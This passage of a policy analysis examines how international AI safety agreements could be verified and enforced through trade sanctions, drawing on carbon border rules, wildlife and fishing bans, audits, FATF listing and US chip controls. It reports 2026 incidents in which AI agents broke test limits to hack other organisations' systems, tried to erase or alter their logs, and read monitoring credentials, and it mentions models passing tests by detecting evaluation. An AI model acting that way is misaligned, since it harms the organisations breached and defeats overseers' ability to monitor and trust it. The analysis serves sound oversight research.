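Most heavy industry in the European Union must buy permits to emit carbon dioxide. To discourage companies from moving production abroad to avoid this cost, the EU introduced the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). It charges importers for the emissions from making iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. At first, importers only had to report these emissions, but the charge applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026.

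Customs officers can't tell from a steel beam how much carbon dioxide its production released. The EU therefore requires information from the plant that made it:

1. The foreign producer calculates its plant's emissions and divides them among the plant's products.
2. An accredited verifier checks the calculation, with visits to the plant.
3. The importer puts the verified figures in a yearly declaration and claims a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad.
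4. The importer gives up one certificate for each remaining tonne of carbon dioxide. The price of a certificate follows the price of EU permits.

The importer's first declaration is due by 30 September 2027. At first, the importer will pay for only a small part of the emissions, because many EU producers still receive free permits. The EU plans to phase these out by 2034, and the border charge will rise as it does.

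An importer without verified figures can use a default value, which the European Commission sets for each product and country. For most goods, the default includes a mark-up of 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, according to *What EU Importers and Non-EU Manufacturers Need to Understand About CBAM Verification*, a guide from SCS Global Services, which sells verification. The mark-up gives cleaner producers a reason to supply their own data.

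Suppose the default for steel from one country is 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel before the mark-up. It would be 2.2 tonnes in 2026 and 2.6 in 2028. If verification were free, importers would choose whichever figure was lower:

| True emissions per tonne of steel | Figure declared in 2026 | Figure declared in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 tonnes | 1.5, verified | 1.5, verified |
| 2.4 tonnes | 2.2, default | 2.4, verified |
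| 3.0 tonnes | 2.2, default | 2.6, default |

The higher mark-up gives the middle plant a reason to reveal its emissions, but the dirtiest plant can still declare less than it emits. An even higher mark-up would reduce this problem but would overcharge clean producers who couldn't find or afford a verifier. According to a version of the rules published by Europalov, the mark-up increases gradually partly because the number of verifiers may take several years to grow.

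The rules also let a producer that lacks data on some of the materials it buys use default values for those and actual figures for others, according to The National Law Review. Importers who bring in no more than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year are exempt. The Commission expected this exemption to spare about 90% of importers while keeping about 99% of emissions within the scheme.

Global emissions may not fall even when the verified figures are accurate. A steel company with one clean plant and one dirty plant could send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Its European customers would pay a lower charge, although the company had not changed how it made any steel.

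The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is the closest existing equivalent of a trade rule on AI used to make goods. A car importer could similarly declare which AI models had helped design the cars and have a verifier check the manufacturer's records. Without such evidence, officials could assume that the manufacturer had used an uncertified model and apply a charge. Officials would then not have to prove a breach for every shipment, but the rule would also penalise honest manufacturers with poor records.

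AI use would be harder to verify than a steel mill's emissions. A verifier can compare the mill's emissions with the fuel and raw materials it bought, but an engineer can download an AI model and use it without leaving a purchase record. Verification would be harder still for complex goods. The Commission has proposed extending CBAM from 2028 to more products further down the supply chain, according to CMS's *CBAM implementation package published and proposals for future expansion*, but an AI rule for cars or medicines would have to start with such complex products.

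### Suspending a whole country's trade

Wildlife and fishing rules often penalise a whole country for failing to control its traders or boats. Under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, a committee can recommend that members stop trading in protected species with a country. In March 2023 it recommended this against Mexico over illegal fishing for totoaba, because the nets also drown the vaquita, a nearly extinct porpoise. The suspension also covered legal exports from other protected species, such as crocodile leather. The committee lifted it within weeks, after Mexico produced an acceptable plan but before the plan's results were known.

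The EU can ban imports of fish caught by a country's vessels if that country's government does too little about illegal fishing. It banned Sri Lankan fish in early 2015 and lifted the ban in mid-2016, after Sri Lanka strengthened its laws and its tracking of boats. The United States has restricted shrimp imports from countries that do not protect sea turtles, which led to a dispute at the World Trade Organization.

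### What made detection work

Physical traces helped most when the people responsible couldn't remove them, as when CFC-11 drifted to a monitoring station in another country. But scientists still had to separate illegal emissions from legal ones. This is difficult because it is hard to know how much old equipment leaks, according to *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*. Factories are also allowed to make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals, and *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* warns that some of this production may be missing from official reports.

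Independent measurement also mattered because the suspects did not control it. The stations in South Korea and Japan did not need China's permission, and the university did not need Volkswagen's. Both groups also took readings over a long enough period, or in varied enough conditions, to find something a single measurement could have missed. The readings could not prove who had decided to break the rules, so other investigators had to establish that.

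Where regulators do need auditors inside a plant, the Gujarat trial strongly supports barring the plant from choosing or paying them directly. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits. In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved changes based on the trial, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of development policy evaluations. India's national audit rules, issued in August 2025, also provide for assigning auditors at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

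Under CBAM, foreign producers normally hire their own verifiers, and the EU relies on accreditation to keep the verifiers honest. Gujarat's auditors also needed official certification and could lose it for false reports, but many still reported pollution levels that independent rechecks contradicted.

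## Model compliance compared with labour and environmental compliance

Labour and environmental inspectors are best at detecting breaches that stay in one place or leave physical evidence, such as a blocked fire exit or a banned gas. Some AI rules cover similar breaches, but others concern what a model can do, which an inspector can't see or physically measure.

| | Labour | Environment | AI models |
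|---|---|---|---|
| Is the thing regulated stable? | Mostly, though a factory can pass work to unlisted subcontractors | Mostly; plants and car designs change slowly | A saved model is fixed, but its developer can retrain it or change its filters and tools within days |
| Does a breach leave a trace outsiders can measure? | Sometimes, in buildings and payrolls | Often, in air or water | Often for a large data centre, rarely for a dangerous ability |
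| Are there witnesses? | Many, and they are often the victims | Some, mainly staff and neighbours | Few, and they may not know about the breach |
| Is there an agreed measure? | For pay and hours, less so for the right to organise | For most pollutants | Roughly for training compute, not for danger |
| Can the subject behave differently under test? | Yes, managers prepare for visits | Yes, as Volkswagen's cars did | Yes, and a model may do so without anyone's instruction |
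| What secrets does inspection expose? | Customers, prices and wages | Production methods | Model weights, training methods and perhaps military work |
| Can harm be undone after detection? | Partly, through back pay and reinstatement | Often slowly; CFC-11 lasts for decades | A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not one that people have downloaded |

### Witnesses, traces and secrets

The biggest difference may be whether anyone who knows about a breach has a reason to report it. A worker dismissed for joining a union knows about the breach at once and has a reason to complain. When a developer releases a model without testing it properly, there may be no victim until someone misuses it. The staff who know about the inadequate testing work for the company and may own shares in it, so they may have less reason to report it.

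Whistleblowers at AI companies often have nothing to report, because a model can have a dangerous ability that nobody at the company has noticed. By contrast, factory managers know when they have locked an exit, and Volkswagen's engineers knew that their software cheated emissions tests. A whistleblower at an AI company can expose a skipped test or a hidden result, but not a danger that was missed in a test done in good faith.

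Witnesses are more useful for exposing a large secret project. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme and that an opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Witnesses could expose an undeclared AI data centre in the same way.

Environmental scientists can sometimes detect violations without witnesses, as they did when instruments in South Korea measured CFC-11 emitted in China. For AI, Harack and colleagues expect satellites and intelligence to show roughly what another country has invested in chips and power, but not to show reliably what the chips are computing. Verifying AI commitments therefore depends much more on the cooperation of the suspected country.

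A country has more to lose by cooperating with checks on AI models than with checks on labour or environmental standards. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose companies' proprietary information. AI developers have an even stronger reason to object, because a rival that copies a model's weights has the model itself, whereas copying a factory's payroll records wouldn't enable a rival to make its products.

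Late detection is also a more serious problem with AI models. Biometric Update points out that nobody can recall a model's weights once they leave the provider's control. A trade sanction could still punish the developer and deter others, but it could not undo the release, whereas a Mexican factory can undo a dismissal by reinstating the worker.

### AI rules that compare well and badly

Limits on the size of a data centre compare well with labour and environmental rules for ease of verification. Inspectors can count chips, and the owner can't hide a building's power supply and cooling during a visit. Harack and colleagues consider computing hardware easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, because it is physical. The main weakness is undeclared data centres, just as it is unlisted subcontractors in the clothing industry.

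Record-keeping rules for AI developers are also fairly comparable to those for factories. An auditor can ask for dated records of a developer's biological tests, much as a factory auditor asks for time cards. A developer can forge these records, but the forgeries have to match chip use, staff messages and other records. A duty to report serious incidents is harder to enforce, because an auditor may not know which reports are missing.

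Limits on what a released model does for its users fall in between. An inspector can buy access under another name, much as the researchers in the Volkswagen emissions case rented ordinary cars. A single prohibited answer may prove a breach if the inspector can reproduce it, but even thousands of acceptable answers are much weaker evidence of compliance, because other users may find prompts the inspector didn't try or remove the safeguards.

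Labour and environmental compliance offer the weakest comparison for a rule that a model must lack a dangerous ability. The closest labour equivalent is the right to organise, since an audit that finds no violations may only mean that workers are too afraid to form a union. Similarly, a model that gives no dangerous answers in a biological test may still have the ability to produce them. Environmental law mostly avoids this problem because it limits what a car emits, rather than what it could emit if someone tampered with it.

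Harack and colleagues find a similar range among possible agreements between governments. They judge that governments could already verify a deal to pool AI resources for a shared project. But they expect only limited verification of rules for AI weapons, even after five years of serious effort.

Governments could start with trade penalties for breaches that are easier to prove. For example, a country that refused to let inspectors count its chips might lose access to new ones, even if governments had not agreed on how dangerous its models were. But a developer could pass every chip inspection, keep perfect records and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons.

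### How breaches came to light in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI models broke limits their developers had set. They were supposed to stay within a test or use only public information, but they entered other organisations' computers.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face | Mainly 8–13 July | Hugging Face within about a week; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement, then the public on 16 July; OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July |
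| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | The agency that runs the portal on 10 September; the public heard on 24 September |
| Anthropic models entered three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in late July | The organisations and the testing firm on 27 July, then the public on 30 July |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies | May | The testing firm told Google in late July | Google told the companies and the authorities; the public heard on 18 September |

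Hugging Face found the intrusion with software that uses language models to pick out suspicious activity, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It did not know whose model was responsible when it published that notice. OpenAI noticed its agents' role only after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted, according to people quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

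OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the two companies worked out what had happened. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate one of its cybersecurity evaluations. Its staff found Hugging Face passwords or keys among the agents' files, and two matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the address of an OpenAI server. The companies relied on both sets of records to identify the source, so an international inspector with access to only one set might not have identified it.

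OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. About a month before that, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research to review only the events of 7 to 13 July. The independent review therefore did not cover how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings.

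In Australia, the affected government agency did not notice the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the breach about eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The company took another four weeks to tell the agency, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

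Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI emailed its warning to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The agency's security team did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after it arrived. A treaty that required developers to report incidents would have to specify who receives the reports and how quickly the recipients must pass them on.

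The Anthropic and Google incidents happened in tests by the same firm, Irregular, which had given the models internet access by mistake. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found its cases, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations involved had noticed them before then, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, so it had either missed one in its search or not searched every relevant test.

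Google did not disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test until the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said that Gemini had stopped by itself in each case and that the company did not need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular considered the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a single issue, but the four companies disclosed them separately, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

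No regulator found any of these breaches first, as far as the public accounts show. One disclosure often led to the next. Hugging Face's notice helped OpenAI identify its agents, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings the same week Irregular was warning other developers, so Anthropic's search may also have helped reveal the Google incidents. If Hugging Face had said nothing, several of the other breaches might still be unknown.

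Companies in Australia currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. But in November the government accepted 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting within a set time and some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The protection seems sensible because in most of these cases only the developer or its contractor was in a position to know about the incident.

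These breaches were probably easier to find than a broken promise about biological weapons would be, because each one left records on someone else's computer and the developers eventually searched for them. A model with a hidden ability to help make a pathogen leaves no such record, and a developer that wanted to cheat would not look for that ability.

### What a failed test proves

False alarms make up a larger share of a test's flags when cheating is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 parties are cheating, and a test catches 80% of the cheats but wrongly flags 10% of the honest parties. It flags 40 cheats and 95 honest parties, so only about 30% of the flagged parties are cheating.

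Inspectors could test the flagged parties again and accuse only those that fail twice. How much this helps depends on whether the two tests make the same mistakes:

| Rule for accusing a party | Cheats accused | Honest parties accused | Chance that an accused party is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails one test | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| It fails two independent tests | 32 | About 10 | 77% |
| It fails two tests, and the second copies the first result half the time | 36 | About 52 | 41% |
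| It fails two tests that always give the same result | 40 | 95 | 30% |

Two tests of the same model could easily be wrong for the same reason. A harmless model may fail two written safety exams because it has a lot of textbook knowledge of virology, while a dangerous one may pass both if it detects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as a laboratory trial with novices or a search of usage logs. The CFC-11 case was convincing partly because air measurements and undercover visits to foam makers supported the same conclusion.

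Requiring two failed tests also lets more cheats escape. If the tests are independent, inspectors accuse 32 of the 50 cheats instead of 40. Missing more cheats may be acceptable if the penalty is a broad trade ban, but probably not if missing one could lead to a biological attack. A government could respond to one failed test with temporary restrictions on the model and save trade sanctions for a confirmed breach.

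Inspectors can also make a failed test stronger evidence of cheating by choosing whom to test. If they test only parties that are the subject of credible complaints, and 30% of those parties are cheating, about 77% of those that fail a single test will be cheating. This matches the result after the second independent test in the first example. Many of Mexico's labour cases benefit from the same effect because they start with petitions from workers.

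The error rates here are invented, and nobody has good ones for tests of dangerous AI abilities. In Gujarat, researchers could estimate how often auditors gave false readings because another team measured the same chimneys. Testers of an AI model would need to know its true abilities to count their mistakes, but those abilities are what the test is meant to measure.

### What makes AI easier to check

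Compliance is in some ways easier to check for AI models than for factories and power plants. Only a few dozen companies build the most capable models, whereas a single clothing brand may have hundreds of suppliers, so an international body could test every frontier model instead of a sample. If it tested 20 developers with the error rates above, it would wrongly flag about two, few enough to investigate individually. However, each false accusation would affect a much larger share of the industry than one against a clothing supplier.

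Chip production is concentrated too, so tracking chips from the factory would be much easier than tracking every sewing machine or boiler.

Inspectors can also make exact copies of a model, so two laboratories can test identical weights thousands of times. The copies don't remember earlier tests unless someone trains them on the results, whereas a factory manager remembers what the last inspector asked, and conditions in the factory differ from visit to visit. If the laboratories get different results, the cause must be the testing or chance. But because the copies are identical, a flaw in a shared test will produce the same wrong answer everywhere.

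Automated logs may be the greatest advantage that model inspectors have over labour and environmental inspectors. Labour inspectors have no record of every conversation in a factory, but Anthropic and OpenAI could search months of their models' activity for breaches that nobody had noticed at the time. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from an attack in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to process the attack code, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own computers. An international inspectorate would probably need to do the same, which would also keep the evidence private.

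Logs are useful only if they are complete and unaltered. According to OpenAI, the models sometimes tried to erase or change their message logs to hide how they got their answers. Axios reported that agents also read 956 stored secrets on the company's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A treaty body should therefore keep hashes of the logs where neither the developer nor its models can reach them. Even then, the developer could choose not to record its most sensitive work.

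### When better monitoring exposes more secrets

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better technology could make an agreement harder to reach. His example is a deal in which the United States and China each declare all training runs above a compute threshold and let the other monitor them.

The monitor might check the declarations by asking how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data moves between them. The same information could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work on national security. Even a simple signed report could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments if analysts combined it with satellite images, hiring records and power use. A government also has to consider what a rival might learn by using future AI systems to analyse the data handed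 over today.

Daley describes a loop:

1. A government fears spying, so it limits what monitors can see.
2. The limits leave more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

Better analysis software makes it easier both to detect breaches and to spy. Technical experts can estimate how many breaches a system would miss, but governments have to decide how many they can tolerate. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came directly from seismology. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

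Arms control also gives reason not to be too pessimistic. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. Daley's warning seems strongest for detailed data about how chips are used. It applies less to a simple chip count, which reveals far less about a laboratory's methods but is also weaker evidence of compliance.

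Daley's main remedy is "filterability", designing the monitoring system to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets. The monitored country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He acknowledges that nobody has shown this would work against a determined government, and that the other country's intelligence agencies would still draw their own conclusions. A confidential test that reveals only a score comes close to filterability, but METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a score alone can be misleading.

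He also wants experts from different countries to test monitoring systems together before governments take fixed positions. Scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, and many of their ideas later went into the 1996 test-ban treaty. But governments would need results much sooner for AI, in short rounds that they could revise as the technology changed.

Speed matters for enforcement as well. If monitors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the other country learns of the breach too late to prevent it. Daley therefore recommends checks during training, a fast process for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps, from closer inspection to loss of market access.

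## When the threat of lost trade changes a government's behaviour

A government tempted to break an AI safety agreement can weigh what it would gain against the trade it expects to lose. Whether the threat works depends on how large the sanctions are, how often inspectors catch violations, how often they accuse innocent countries, and whether other governments actually impose the sanctions.

### When cheating pays

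Five quantities matter:

- *G* is the gain from cheating, such as reaching a better model sooner.
- *S* is what the trade sanction would cost the accused country.
- *p* is the chance that inspectors accuse a country that cheats.
- *f* is the chance that they accuse a country that complies.
- *q* is the chance that other members impose the sanction after an accusation.

A country that cheats gains *G* and expects to lose *pqS*. A country that complies gains nothing, but it still expects to lose *fqS*, because inspectors may accuse it by mistake. Complying is the better choice when −*fqS* > *G* − *pqS*, which rearranges to:

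(*p* − *f*)*qS* > *G*

The condition depends on *p* − *f* rather than on *p* alone. If inspectors accused everybody, they would catch every cheat, but nobody would have a reason to comply.

Suppose that cheating is worth $20 billion to a government and the sanction would cost it $100 billion. Other members impose the sanction after 80% of accusations, and inspectors wrongly accuse 5% of compliant countries. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, cheating raises the government's expected loss from sanctions from $4 billion to $40 billion. The extra $36 billion is more than the government would gain, so it complies. If inspectors catch only 20%, the expected loss rises to just $16 billion, and the government cheats because the extra $12 billion is less than its gain.

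With these numbers, inspectors need to catch at least 30% of breaches to deter cheating. If they catch only 20%, cheating would add just $15 billion to the expected loss even if the IAIO's enforcement clause made the sanction certain, so members' greater determination to impose it could not make up for the low detection rate. A sanction of more than about $167 billion would be enough in theory, but it would create a different problem.

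### When joining pays

Nobody can force a government to sign. It will join only if membership is worth more than the cost of complying plus the risk of a false accusation. Suppose that complying costs the same $20 billion that a cheat would save, and that an outsider is free to ignore the rules. If *B* is the benefit of membership, such as easier access to chips and markets, joining and complying pays when:

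*B* > *G* + *fqS*

A heavier sanction makes this condition harder to meet, because a false accusation then costs more and an honest government has more reason to stay out. The table shows what each choice is worth, in billions of dollars, to a government that values membership at $25 billion. Staying out is worth zero, and members still impose the sanction after 80% of accusations.

| Breaches caught | False alarms | Cost of sanction | Join and comply | Join and cheat | Best choice |
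|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 100 | +1.0 | −15.0 | Join and comply |
| 20% | 5% | 100 | +1.0 | +9.0 | Join and cheat |
| 20% | 5% | 170 | −1.8 | −2.2 | Stay out |
| 20% | 1% | 135 | +3.9 | +3.4 | Join and comply |

Raising the sanction to $170 billion stops the cheating but also makes the government unwilling to be a member. Cutting false alarms to 1% solves both problems with a smaller sanction. Governments will also count the risk of a politically motivated accusation as part of *f*, so a body they trust to be fair can threaten heavier penalties without losing members.

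The IAIO plan mostly avoids the entry problem because a country that loses its certificate is in roughly the same position as one that never had one, so *S* and *B* are about equal. If both are $100 billion, joining and complying is worth $76 billion and the government will certainly join. But if inspectors catch only 20% of breaches, joining and cheating is worth $84 billion. A trade ban on outsiders can therefore lead governments to join an agreement they do not intend to keep.

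Rewards are another way to raise *B*, as when the United States offered Cambodia larger clothing quotas. A falsely accused country then loses its bonus but keeps its existing trade. However, somebody has to pay for the reward every year, even for countries that would have complied anyway.

### What a review of 224 studies found

Trager and colleagues support their proposal with research on which treaties work. They say an agreement is most likely to succeed when governments enforce it through their trade and finance laws, but the research they cite supports a narrower claim.

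*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties that govern trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not.

The success of tariff agreements is weak evidence that the IAIO could use trade to enforce a safety treaty, because tariff agreements are themselves about trade. The more relevant finding is that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice with the potential to improve treaties on other subjects. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, likewise say only that enforcement could make such treaties more effective.

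"Enforcement" also covers much more than trade sanctions. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a research plan that appears to describe the same project, gives legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming" as examples. An average across all of these does not measure how well trade bans work. Governments may also accept strict enforcement mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

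Trade agreements also have an advantage that safety agreements lack. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange benefits, so each has a reason to enforce what it was promised. If Canada wrongly raises a tariff on Brazilian steel, Brazilian exporters lose money and Brazil can eventually withdraw a similar benefit from Canada. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. Disarmament treaties rely on independent inspection because every country has an interest in each of the others keeping its word.

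AI safety seems closest to disarmament. If a developer in one country releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, every other country is at risk, but none can usefully respond by releasing a dangerous model of its own. The Montreal Protocol is therefore better evidence for the IAIO than tariff agreements, because it used trade restrictions to support an environmental rule. However, financial help and profitable substitutes may also explain its success.

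### What a place on the grey list costs

FATF's "grey list" names countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks and investors may become more cautious about a listed country, and researchers have tried to measure the cost.

In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was grey-listed, or about $30 billion for a $400 billion economy. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer bank payments from abroad, although the number they sent did not change.

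Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017), however, found that listing had no consistent effect on bank flows in a study of more than 100 countries. The effect is hard to isolate because countries are often listed when investors already have other reasons to leave, such as political instability. The IMF estimate is probably best read as evidence that the cost can be large, rather than as a figure that applies to every country.

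Listing by FATF seems to change laws. Julia Morse (2019) found that listed governments criminalised terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted ones. This fits FATF's figures, in which countries did much better at passing laws than at getting results. A government under financial pressure will do what gets it off the list, and passing a law is easier than securing a conviction.

Grey-listing also has an unusually high *q*, because thousands of banks respond without waiting for governments to agree on a sanction. An AI certificate could have a similar effect if insurers, cloud companies and investors avoided countries without one. But banks are careful about grey-listed countries partly because their own regulators can fine them for handling dirty money. Insurers, cloud companies and investors would need a comparable reason to care about AI certificates.

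The grey list has mostly contained small and middle-sized economies. In 2016, FATF's evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on revealing who owns companies, but FATF did not put it on the list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not list it either, despite Ukraine's requests.

### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus has modelled a trade penalty that targets outsiders, as the IAIO's would. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he imagined a group of countries that agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside it. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton with tariffs from zero to 10%.

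Without a tariff, no group that made more than minimal cuts was stable, because each region did better by leaving and letting the others pay for the cuts. At the two lower carbon prices, tariffs of a few percent were enough to bring in all or nearly all of the regions. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff was not enough, because *G* had grown faster than the penalty for staying out.

The tariff covered all goods, whatever their carbon content, because Nordhaus considered duties on carbon content alone too complicated and too weak to attract members. The same objection could also apply to the narrower version of the IAIO's import ban, which would cover only AI services and products that contain a model.

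Trade penalties work under easier conditions in Nordhaus's model than they would for AI. Everyone can see whether a region has a carbon price, so detection is almost certain and false alarms are rare. The model also assumes that regions facing the tariff do not retaliate, and Nordhaus wanted new trade rules to forbid retaliation. Neither assumption is safe for an AI agreement, because training runs can be secret and the countries involved already threaten each other's trade.

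### American chip controls at the end of 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls are the best available guide to whether a government will maintain a costly restriction and how well the target can cope with it. They don't test the deterrence condition directly, because China can't get them lifted by meeting a safety standard.

American policy has moved in both directions during 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China, and had them decide case by case instead. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing in the United States, checks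 on buyers, and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity sold to American customers. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff.

By 11 May, officials had approved the sale of 879,868 such chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. If they are right, *q* can fall a long way when companies in the country imposing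 a restriction want to sell.

China then refused many of the chips. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing wants its technology companies to use Chinese processors. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but gave no reason. A threat to withhold chips has less force against a government that is already turning them away. But Chinese companies have been renting American chips in other countries, which shows that China still needs advanced computing power.

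The newest rule targets that rental business. It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit also covers companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo.

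The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. If each chip could perform 10^15 operations per second and ran at 40% of that capacity, 750 of them would take about 39 days to reach 10^24 operations, the example threshold in the IAIO paper. Linked data centres count together, so a company can't avoid the limit by renting 500 chips in each of several connected buildings. But the exporter and the data centre have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, and a customer can set up shell companies to hide its ownership.

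### Pressure on third countries

The November rule also comes close to judging governments by how well they supervise companies in their territory. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the US Commerce Secretary considers these countries a "higher-than-normal risk" for passing chips on elsewhere. The department also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them.

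This resembles jurisdictional certification with the United States as the only judge. A government that wants to get off the list has to guess what would satisfy the US government, because no international body has written a standard or offers an audit. A published standard would give it a clearer reason to improve its oversight.

Malaysia may already be responding to American pressure. In July 2025, it began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips. Shortly before, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A verifier would need these records to count chips. Malaysia may have had other reasons, such as the strain that data centres put on its power supply, but its large data centre industry also depends on American hardware.

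The United States briefly had a policy even closer to the IAIO plan. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into groups with different access to chips and restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models. According to *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to give access to companies and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. A country that had invested in those measures would have received nothing in return, which is a good reason to want the promise of access written into a treaty.

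### Two models offline for 18 days

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them. The order took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As far as lawyers and reporters know, this was the first time the government had applied export controls to individual models.

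The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. A login check would not have been enough, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), because other companies had built the models into their own software, which might automatically pass on requests from foreign staff or customers.

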